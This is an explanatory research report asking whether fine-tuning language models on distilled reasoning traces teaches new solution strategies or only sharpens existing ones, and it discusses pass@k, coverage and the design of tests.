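# Does supervised fine-tuning on distilled reasoning traces teach language models new solution strategies?

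## What is being asked, and the training methods involved

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long worked solution before giving an answer. Developers often make one by distillation. They take an existing model, the student, and train it on worked solutions from a stronger model, the teacher. Researchers agree that students trained this way improve a great deal at competition mathematics and programming, but disagree about what the students have learned. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro et al., 2025) compared models before and after this training and concluded that it "teaches new solution strategies absent in the Base model". *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) holds that the ability to reason is already in the model and that the training "just activates it".

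If the worked solutions only draw out what the student model learned in pretraining, a small set should be enough, and pretraining should limit what the student can do. If they teach new strategies, better teachers and more varied solutions should keep extending what it can do. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and code, with open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, and may not apply to larger models or other kinds of work.

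### Base models, traces and strategies

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) on trillions of tokens of text, but has not yet had any of the training discussed here. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes on the way to an answer. Researchers at first prompted models to write chains of thought. Later they began to train models on chains of thought directly, as the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

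In this report, a trace is a worked solution used as a training example, usually one written by a teacher. A trajectory is a complete solution attempt that a model samples for a problem.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, includes some of the model's traces, and one of them illustrates what a solution strategy is. The problem concerns a sum of n square roots, √((2k−1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n, where the positive numbers aₖ add up to 17. The task is to find the one n for which the sum's smallest possible value is a whole number. The trace begins with geometry. Each root is the hypotenuse of a right triangle, so the sum is the length of a path from the origin to the point (17, n²). The shortest such path is a straight line of length √(n⁴ + 289), which would settle the minimum at once. But the model switches to Lagrange multipliers,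 a calculus technique for minimising under a constraint, and reaches the same formula after a page of algebra. The trace then contains a comment that this looks too simple, followed by a check of the earlier steps and a factoring step that gives n = 12.

Geometry and Lagrange multipliers are two solution strategies for the same problem, and both give the same answer. Pausing to recheck is a working habit rather than a strategy, and it could be used with either one. A student trained on this trace could learn the calculus, the rechecking, both, or neither.

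### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict the text of given example solutions token by token. Distillation, as the word is used here, is SFT on a teacher's traces. For a problem x and a trace with tokens y₁ to y_N, the loss that training tries to make small is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, average over all traces in the training set. Here p is the probability that the model gives to the trace's next token when it has the problem and all the earlier tokens of the trace in front of it. The sum covers the reasoning and the final answer.

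In each update, the student model processes a batch of the teacher's traces and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position. A trace token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The optimiser then adjusts the student's parameters slightly to lower the total loss, which makes the trace's tokens more probable. The teacher's tokens affect the update most where the student found them improbable, and only weakly where the student would have written much the same thing.

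This loss doesn't depend on whether a step is right, so it treats an arithmetic slip in the trace the same way as the idea that solves the problem. The student also never generates its own text during training, because every prediction continues from the teacher's text.

The reinforcement learning (RL) discussed here trains a model on its own attempts, without showing it worked solutions. In DeepSeek's version, the model samples 16 solutions to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise (a further reward covers formatting). An algorithm called GRPO then raises the probability of solutions that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same answer reward, so that reward gives GRPO no basis for favoring any of them. At any one step, RL can therefore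 strengthen only what the model already produces occasionally, though small changes may add up over thousands of steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can raise the probability of text that the student model would almost never have sampled. If either method brings in strategies from outside, SFT is therefore the more likely one, but whether it does so in practice has to be tested empirically.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

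DeepSeek first applied RL alone to a base model with 671 billion parameters. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Both figures are pass@1, the probability that a single sampled trajectory ends in the correct answer. DeepSeek then trained DeepSeek-R1 in a longer sequence of SFT and RL stages.

DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning traces from a version partway through that sequence. It sampled several solutions per problem, kept only the correct ones, and threw out those that mixed languages or were hard to read. The mathematics traces averaged about 6,100 tokens. DeepSeek added some 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and factual questions, for a total of roughly 800,000. It then fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on this data for two to three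 passes. These models got no RL, although *DeepSeek-R1* notes that adding it could raise their scores substantially.

| Model | Trained from | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
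| Distilled Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

All scores are pass@1 in percent. MATH-500 has 500 competition math problems, GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. The smallest student beat GPT-4o, then a leading general-purpose model, by almost 20 points on AIME but scored well below it on science and code.

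These scores compare the students with other models, not with the models they started from, so they don't show much about what the training added. A second experiment is more useful. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for its 32B student, with more than 10,000 steps of RL instead of traces. That model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the distilled one, so the traces supplied something that the model did not find by trial and error in that many steps. This may have been a set of strategies. Or the base model may already have had everything it needed at low probability, and imitation may raise that probability faster than RL, which relies on the model sampling good solutions by chance.

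### Large gains from a thousand examples

A student model could have learned a great deal from 800,000 samples. Two papers that appeared within about a month of DeepSeek's made it less obvious that this had happened.

Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each. They then selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. To ensure difficulty, they discarded questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, one of which was the student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The student's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, or from 8 to 15 of 30 problems, and from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500. It reached 56.7% on AIME when the researchers also kept it from stopping early, by suppressing the marker that ends its reasoning and adding the word "Wait". Training on all 59,000 traces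 gave 53.3% on AIME, which on 30 problems is no clear improvement over the selected thousand. By the researchers' own grading, only 53.6% of the thousand traces were correct.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same student on 817 examples. The solutions came from official answers, human experts and models including DeepSeek-R1. The researchers read them together to work out what makes a solution good, then selected the best ones using rule-based filters and a language model. The student's score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH-500. The starting scores differ between the two papers partly because one took a single most-likely answer per AIME problem and the other averaged over 16 samples. Training the student instead on 100,000 ordinary step-by-step solutions from a public collection lowered its AIME score to 6.5%.

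To explain this, Ye and colleagues hypothesize that if pretraining has already encoded a domain's knowledge, a few well-made demonstrations of how to use it are enough to bring out sophisticated reasoning. They tested this by using the same 817 examples to train Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size whose pretraining included less mathematics, and of lower quality. It scored 10.0% on AIME. The thesis *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes more firmly that 1,000 examples are enough because the capability is already latent in the pretrained weights.

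I think that conclusion outruns the evidence.

A small training set can teach few separate facts, but a few demonstrations may be enough to teach a general method. Richer pretraining could also help a model learn new methods faster, which would explain the older Qwen's failure equally well. Both papers also started from an Instruct model, which its developer had already trained further after pretraining, so any latent abilities may not have come from pretraining alone.

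Muennighoff and colleagues also sampled 64 answers per problem from the untrained student and took the most frequent one, but this was still less accurate than the trained model. Majority voting can miss problems that the student solves only rarely. If a correct answer appears twice in 64 samples and a wrong one appears ten times, the vote picks the wrong one. Testing whether the student could already solve a problem requires a different measure, such as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled trajectories is correct.

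### Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning

Few developers now stop at SFT if they have the resources for further training. Mistral AI describes a typical sequence in *Ministral 3* (2026), its report on a family of models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. To make the reasoning version of each model, Mistral fine-tunes the pretrained model on a mixture of short solutions and long reasoning traces, applies RL first on mathematics, code and visual problems and then on general tasks, and finally trains it on preferences between answers. Plain SFT made the 3B model wordy and prone to endless repetition, so Mistral trained that model to match a larger model's full output probabilities, which also made the later RL more stable.

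*TRACE* (2026) reports scores for each training route on a diagnostic task for AI agents, using a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters. The untrained model scored 0.159, compared with 0.434 after RL alone, 0.637 after SFT alone, and 0.757 after SFT followed by RL. RL alone scored lower than SFT partly because only 68% of that model's decisions were in a format the scoring program could read, compared with all of them after SFT. A model can therefore gain many points from SFT without learning a better way to solve the problem.

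### Three possible answers

Distillation may teach the student new strategies, meaning correct methods that the base model lacked. "Lacked" is a matter of degree, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. In practice it means that the method would not appear in any feasible number of samples from the base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) provides some evidence for this view from small models trained on puzzles that require a sequence of moves. For the larger of these models, SFT with reasoning traces gave the best chance of at least one success in 16 tries, especially on harder puzzles, though it did worse on a single try than SFT on the moves alone. The range of candidate solutions seems to have widened, which would be unexpected if training merely favoured solutions that were already there.

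Fine-tuning may also only sharpen the model, which means raising the probability of correct solutions that the base model could already produce. If a base model uses Lagrange multipliers once in 200 attempts at DeepSeek's square-root problem, and half the time after training, its pass@1 has risen a great deal but it has not learned a new strategy. The remark in *s1* that training "just activates" an existing ability fits this answer best.

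The remaining possibility, which Yu and colleagues call the Behavioral Hypothesis, is that the student learns to organise what it already knows into step-by-step reasoning, by breaking problems up, linking steps and sustaining a long derivation. They do not rule out that some knowledge also transfers. Ye and colleagues found a result consistent with this hypothesis when they trained models on solutions of five quality levels to the same 500 problems. Training on the best-organised and most thoroughly checked solutions led to AIME scores about 15 points higher than training on the sketchiest. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) adds theoretical support. It proves that, in an idealised search task, a student fine-tuned on an RL-trained model's traces avoids exponential growth in the time it needs to reach a solution, and it attributes this to the backtracking in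 those traces.

This last answer makes the other two harder to test. A base model may already be able to use Lagrange multipliers and still fail the square-root problem every time because it makes an algebra mistake and doesn't check its work. Once it has learned to recheck, it solves the problem for the first time using a strategy it already had.

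## How to tell a new strategy from an old one used more often

A test for new strategies has to fix in advance how rare a strategy must be to count as absent, because softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores into token probabilities, never gives exactly zero. Yue, Chen and colleagues note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that even tokens drawn uniformly at random would eventually form a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of samples.

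Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, count a problem as within a model's reach if a single attempt succeeds with a probability above a small threshold, typically between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The threshold is a convention that reflects how much sampling is practical, so a method just below it is no different in kind from one just above.

Researchers have to estimate the success probability p from samples. Kim and colleagues sample 256 trajectories per problem and treat the problem as out of reach if all of them fail. The chance of 256 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁵⁶, which is 5% when p is about 1.2%, so 256 failures put p below that level with 95% confidence. But p could still be 0.5%, since a model with that success rate fails 256 times in a row 28% of the time. The 95% upper bound on p is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples, so getting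 it below 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples.

Sampling settings can also hide a strategy that a model already has. Yue and colleagues, like Matsutani and colleagues, sample at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. Top-p sampling then keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough to make up 95% of the total probability. Suppose a solution has to begin with a token that the model gives a probability of 1%, while another token has the remaining 99%. At temperature 0.6 the rare token's share falls to about 0.05%, and the top-p rule then removes it. The solution will never appear at these settings, although sampling from the model's original probabilities would start it about once in a hundred attempts. Yue and colleagues chose the temperature because both models they compared did well at it. That makes sense for measuring accuracy, but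 it is a poor way to choose a temperature for showing that a model lacks a strategy.

### Pass@k and coverage

Pass@1 for a problem is simply p. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and a model's pass@k on a benchmark is the average over its problems. A problem with p = 0.005 adds almost nothing to pass@1, but its pass@256 is 72%.

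To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n trajectories, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k trajectories that contain no success. With 2 correct trajectories out of 10, for example, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 0.53. Putting p = 2/10 into the earlier formula gives 0.49. That shortcut comes out too low on average, while the estimate from groups is unbiased.

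When k equals n, the estimate for a problem is 1 if any trajectory was correct and 0 otherwise. Its average over a benchmark is coverage, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in a large fixed number of samples. Yue and colleagues use 128 samples per problem for MATH-500 and 1,024 for AIME 2024. Coverage comes closest to measuring whether a model has learned new strategies, but it is noisy because a single correct trajectory can change a problem's score from 0 to 1. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that rankings of models become unstable when k is close to n.

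Kim and colleagues use a made-up benchmark of three problems to show that pass@1 and pass@k can rank two models differently.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability, problem 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Success probability, problem 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Success probability, problem 3 | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| Pass@1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Pass@256 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Model 1 is better on a single attempt, but model 2 is already ahead at two attempts, by 0.75 to 0.66. With 256 attempts, both models are almost certain to solve the first two problems, but model 1 has only a 54% chance of solving the third. If model 2 were a base model and model 1 the same model after training, pass@1 would rise by ten points even though the model had almost lost the ability to solve the third problem.

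On any one problem, the model with the higher pass@1 also has the higher pass@k. The ranking can reverse only when scores are averaged over problems, which is a good reason to compare models problem by problem. A student that learned to solve five problems and lost the ability to solve five others could have the same average pass@k curve as one that learned nothing.

### Problems solved, wording and method

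Coverage measures how many problems a model solves, not which methods it uses. Some studies instead measure how much the text of a model's solutions varies. Yang, Zhang and colleagues analyse a competition problem in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) that shows how one of these three can change without the others. A child has 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes and builds towers of 8 cubes, leaving one cube out. How many different towers are possible?

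One method is to split the problem into cases by the colour of the unused cube. There are 280 towers if it is red, 420 if it is blue and 560 if it is green, which makes 1,260. The other is to notice that every tower of 8 becomes exactly one tower of 9 when the child puts the last cube on top. The answer is then the number of ways to arrange all nine cubes, 9!/(2!·3!·4!), which is also 1,260.

Suppose a base model always solves the problem correctly by splitting it into cases. If training teaches it the nine-cube method, it has learned a new strategy, but its coverage stays the same. If training only makes it take the colours in different orders and explain itself at different lengths, it still uses the same method, even though its text is more varied. If the base model instead always gets the blue case wrong, better arithmetic alone will let it solve the problem with the method it already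 uses, which raises its coverage.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, found that a model trained with RL can solve more problems and vary its wording more while using fewer approaches. They count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ in mathematical tools, problem setup, or viewpoint, such as coordinates versus classical geometry. They used GPT-5.2 to sort solutions by this definition. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with RL, pass@32 on a set of olympiad problems rose from 60.3% to 64.4%, but the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions, measured on a separate set of 150 problems, fell from 2.30 to 1.79. A version of RL that also rewarded varied wording reached a pass@32 of 65.9%, with only 1.52 approaches. Its measured variety of wording rose during the later part of training, and about 81% of that increase came from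 pairs of solutions that used the same approach.

Standard measures of text similarity are poor at distinguishing solution strategies. Correct solutions to the same problem share much of their text whatever their method, because they restate the question, set up the same quantities and format the answer in the same way. In Lee and colleagues' sample, the median word overlap was 61%. Small changes of notation, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, also made solutions with the same method score as less similar than solutions with different methods. Matsutani and colleagues' claim that SFT teaches new strategies relies on grouping similar text, so it has the same weakness.

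Sorting solutions by method is better, but the boundaries are partly a matter of judgment. Lee and colleagues had two people label each of 80 pairs of solutions, and the two labels agreed for 80% of the pairs. GPT-5.2 matched the final labels on 85%. In the cube problem, one model started from all 3⁸ colourings of a tower and subtracted those that used too many cubes of some colour. Yang and colleagues grouped this with splitting into cases, but someone applying Lee and colleagues' definition might well call it a different approach.

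Counts of methods also usually include only correct solutions. A base model that often starts on the right method but always makes a mistake would appear not to have the method. Lee and colleagues required at least 16 correct solutions per problem from every version of their 3B model, including the base model. That makes the counts reliable, but it leaves out the problems that the base model can't solve, where a new strategy would make the most difference.

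If a method doesn't appear in a few attempts, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Yang and colleagues asked four leading models to solve 20 problems in as many ways as they could, and compared the results with 55 methods from human solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 28 of the 55 in its first run, and a second run raised the total to 36. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) uses a similar measure with more samples. It merges known human methods for each AIME problem that share a core idea, then reports the fraction of the resulting methods that a model finds in n attempts.

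### Testing a solution without sampling it

Researchers can also measure how probable the trained model's solutions are under the base model. Yue and colleagues do this with perplexity, which is exp(L/T) for a solution of T tokens, where L is the same sum of negative log probabilities that SFT minimizes. A value near 1 means the model could predict nearly every token. On two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model, the RL-trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, in the range of the solutions that the base model was most likely to write.

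Measuring a solution's perplexity under the base model avoids the limits of sampling, but perplexity is an average and can hide the step that matters. Suppose the base model gives 999 tokens of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9 each, and gives the remaining token, which introduces the key idea, a probability of one in a million. The perplexity is 1.13, compared with 1.11 if that token were as predictable as the rest. The solution's perplexity looks ordinary, even though the base model would almost never write it. A better check would be to find the least probable steps and see whether they contain the strategy.

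### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A program that checks only the final answer gives full credit for a lucky guess, which becomes a serious problem at large k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that guessed uniformly at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1%, but its expected coverage with 1,024 samples would be 64%. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme case, a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached the correct answer to every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts.

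*INFUSER* (2026) limits lucky guesses by leaving pure multiple-choice tasks out of its pass@k curves. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 because more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer. Stopping there limits guessing, but 32 failures only put p below about 9%, which is far too weak a bound to conclude that the model lacks a method. Guessing is less of a problem in programming tasks, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

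Dragoi and colleagues propose a stricter measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weight k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 256, 95% of the weight is on values of τ below 1.2%, so pass@256 depends almost entirely on whether a model ever succeeds. On problem types that differed from the training problems, their model solved 14.9% of problems at least 20% of the time before GRPO training and 22.7% after it. When the required success rate was 80%, the model solved 1.1% of problems before training and 12.0% after it.

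Cover@τ is a good measure of reliability, but it can't distinguish new strategies from sharpening. If training raises a method's success rate on a problem from 1% to 50%, the problem newly counts as solved under Cover@0.2, even though the base model already had the method.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, instead check the reasoning as well as the answer. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts a trajectory as a success only if both are correct. If D of G trajectories pass both checks, the estimate for a problem is 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K), which is the usual pass@k formula with a stricter count. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RL. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k as the number of attempts grew, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024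 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues also read many of the solutions by hand and found that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning.

An 8-billion-parameter model checked the solutions. Sampling more attempts makes it more likely both that some reach the right answer by luck and that the checker wrongly accepts at least one of those. If 100 of 1,024 attempts reach the right answer by luck, and the checker wrongly accepts 2% of such solutions, the chance that it accepts at least one is 87%. Wen and colleagues ran the checker several times on each solution and compared lenient and strict ways of combining the results, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

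Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand and got results more favorable to base models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they examined the 25 problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could occasionally get right without reasoning, which cut the set from 30 to 18. The base model solved seven of the remaining problems in fewer than 5% of attempts. One was unclear, and five of the other six had at least one solution with correct reasoning. These findings are compatible with Wen and colleagues' result, because a base model can produce many lucky answers and still produce a genuine solution.

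People can disagree about what counts as a genuine solution, as one of Yue and colleagues' examples shows. In a town of 900 people, everyone owns candy hearts, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a garden spade. Of these people, 437 own exactly two of the four things and 234 own exactly three. The task is to find how many own all four. After two failed attempts, Qwen2.5-7B adds up the number of things everyone owns and subtracts the repeats, counting one for each person with two things, two for each person with three and three for each person with four. This method is right, but the model writes the total as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and the repeats for people with two or three things as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel out, so it gets the correct answer of 73.

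Yue and colleagues present this as a correct solution, but a strict check of the reasoning should reject it. It is still good evidence that the base model has the strategy, because the model set up the right count and went wrong only in the arithmetic. CoT-Pass@K and similar measures would therefore miss some strategies that a base model has.

### Token limits, prompts and answer formats

A model can also fail a problem because its solution hits the test's limit on output length before reaching an answer. Distilled students often write thousands of tokens, so a short limit can hide what they have learned. In other comparisons, a short limit hurts the untrained model more. Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, found that correcting one such limit turned an apparent gain from fine-tuning on GSM8K into a large loss.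 *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reports a similar effect within single solutions. Some of Ministral-3's apparent breakthroughs disappeared when the limit on the rest of the solution rose from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, because the model could then solve the problem from almost the beginning. Gemma-4's early breakthroughs remained.

The answer format can affect a model's score just as much. Gan and colleagues had a model they had not fine-tuned answer the same questions in four formats, including plain text and a data field. On one set of science questions, its accuracy varied by as much as 70 points. A base model hasn't been trained to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it, so SFT can seem to add problem-solving ability when it has only taught the format.

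Yue and colleagues gave both models the same prompt, with no worked examples, and a limit of 16,384 tokens. But using the same prompt doesn't make the comparison fair if one of the models was trained on it. A fairer test of whether the base model lacks something would use the prompt and settings that suit it best. Results at a single setting are also weak evidence about other settings. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares a base model and an RL-trained one at 23 sampling settings, with 1 to 16 attempts.

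### Familiar problems and small benchmarks

If a test problem and its solution were in the pretraining data, the base model may recall the method rather than work it out. Its coverage then overstates what it could do on a new problem, which makes training look less useful than it is. Wen and colleagues found the largest gap between their two models on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data had been collected. On MATH-500 and another older benchmark, the base model usually succeeded within a few attempts. Wen and colleagues couldn't tell whether those problems were easy or the model had seen them, because the developer hasn't published the training data. Overlap between the test problems and the training traces makes training look more useful than it is, because the student can copy a method for one problem and appear to have learned it in general.

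Scores on small benchmarks depend a good deal on which problems happen to be included. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model's true success rate on problems of this kind is 50%, choosing a different 30 would typically move its score by about 9 points, even with unlimited samples per problem. In one of Yue and colleagues' comparisons, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The models therefore differed on only four problems. If each of the four were equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same one an eighth of the time. Only testing on more problems would reduce this uncertainty.

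### What a decisive test would need

A convincing test would use problems that appear in neither the base model's pretraining data nor the fine-tuning traces. Each problem would be solvable by a known method that people could recognise in a solution, and ideally would have no easy alternative. The test would count how often the base and fine-tuned models try the method, including in failed attempts, because if it counted only successes, better arithmetic could look like a new strategy.

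A fair test of what the base model can do would sample from its full distribution, with a suitable prompt and enough tokens to finish. To claim that a method appears less than once in 1,000 attempts, researchers would need about 3,000 attempts at each problem in which it never appears.

Researchers should also describe the strategy to the base model and see whether it can carry it out. If it can, the model already knew how to use the strategy, and training taught it when to do so. Lee and colleagues did something similar to select their problems. GPT-5.2 suggested four approaches to each problem, and they kept those that a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, could follow to a correct answer.

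Finally, the test would need a second student, trained for the same amount but on traces that never use the method. Both students would learn to write long solutions, check their work and format their answers. If only the student trained on the method began using it on new problems, the method must have come from the traces. Kim and colleagues run a partial version of this control by training a student only on problems that its base model could already solve.

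Such a test would take a lot of computation and labor. Sampling 3,000 solutions to each of 100 problems, at 6,000 tokens per solution, would generate 1.8 billion tokens for each model, and somebody would then have to identify the method used in each of the 300,000 solutions.

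## Problems that become solvable after fine-tuning

An easier test is to count the problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts, before and after training. Yue and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three models made from it: Oat-Zero (trained with RL alone), the developer's Instruct version, and the 7B student that DeepSeek distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They report that the distilled model's pass@k curve lies "consistently and significantly above" the base model's. RL-trained models in the same paper usually solve more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher, while RL stays within what the base model could already do.

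### Reading the curves at large k

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it at several points on 821 olympiad-level problems.

| | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps of RL | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By the end of training, the model was almost three times as likely to solve a problem on the first try, but with 256 tries it solved fewer problems than the base model. The first-try gain therefore came mainly from problems that the base model already solved occasionally. That explanation doesn't work when a trained model still solves more problems than its base model after many tries, because it is then solving some problems that the base model tends to miss every time.

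These two inferences aren't equally strong, though. If the base model catches up, it could already solve the problems, lucky guesses aside, but if it doesn't, it may only need more attempts. Suppose distillation sharpens the model, raising its success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 30%. With 64 attempts each, the student is almost certain to solve the problem, while the base model has a 6% chance.

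Base models keep solving more problems well beyond 64 attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-14B-Base solved 66.1% of AIME 2024 problems within 64 attempts, 75.9% within 256 and 90.0% within 1,024. Some of those AIME successes may be guesses, but on a set of programming problems, where guessing matters much less, the same model still rose from 51.3% within 64 attempts to 63.1% within 1,024.

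Some newer RL models also stay ahead of their starting models, so if a persistent gap counts as new capability, RL can produce it too. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27B model to write formal program specifications, first with SFT and then with RL. At 256 attempts, the RL model solved 96.3% of the test problems, compared with 85.7% for the SFT model it started from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that RL on a graded sequence of problems made 226 of 538 cases solvable where a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem. The starting model would probably have solved some of those 226 in another 256 attempts, since 256 failures can't rule out a success rate of 0.5%.

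Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, sampled 64 solutions from the same distilled student for each problem in six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024. They averaged the results over the benchmarks.

| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 37.9 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RL | 51.0 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B student | 52.6 | 79.5 |

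The two trained models score nearly the same on a single attempt. At 64 attempts, the RL model's lead over the base model has almost disappeared, and the distilled model's lead has shrunk from 14.7 points to 4.1. The direction of this result agrees with Yue and colleagues, but most of the distilled model's advantage looks like sharpening. Even the remaining 4.1 points may not all come from the traces, because the distilled model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which its developer had pretrained further on mathematics, and the table compares it with the general model. However, the easier benchmarks leave little room for improvement at 64 attempts, so the gain on hard problems may be larger than the average.

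Smaller fine-tuning runs don't always produce a gain. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5B model on solutions to 10,000 problems that mix reasoning with code, and found no significant rise in pass@k at large k. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave models 64 attempts at each of 300 tasks. The base model solved 243 and the SFT version 247. In one category of 100 tasks, the SFT version solved three that the base model had not, but failed seven that the base model had solved. Differences this small could be due to chance.

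### Which AIME problems become solvable

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, looked at which problems a student gains. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on varying numbers of correct DeepSeek-R1 traces and tested each version on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, usually with eight attempts per problem. They also tested public models, and used the results to sort the problems into four tiers:

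- Easy (4 problems): the starting model solves them more than half the time.
- Medium (10): models fine-tuned on about 1,000 traces solve them more than half the time.
- Hard (12): everything that fits none of the other tiers.
- Extremely hard (4): the tier for problems on which every model scores below 10%.

The first four columns of figures below give average accuracy in percent, and the last gives the number of problems solved at least once.

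| Training traces | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 200 | 78.1 | 58.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 16 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 26 (in 32 attempts) |
| 2,000 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 25 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 23 |
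| 10,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 25 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 itself | 100.0 | 98.8 | 78.1 | 9.4 | 27 |

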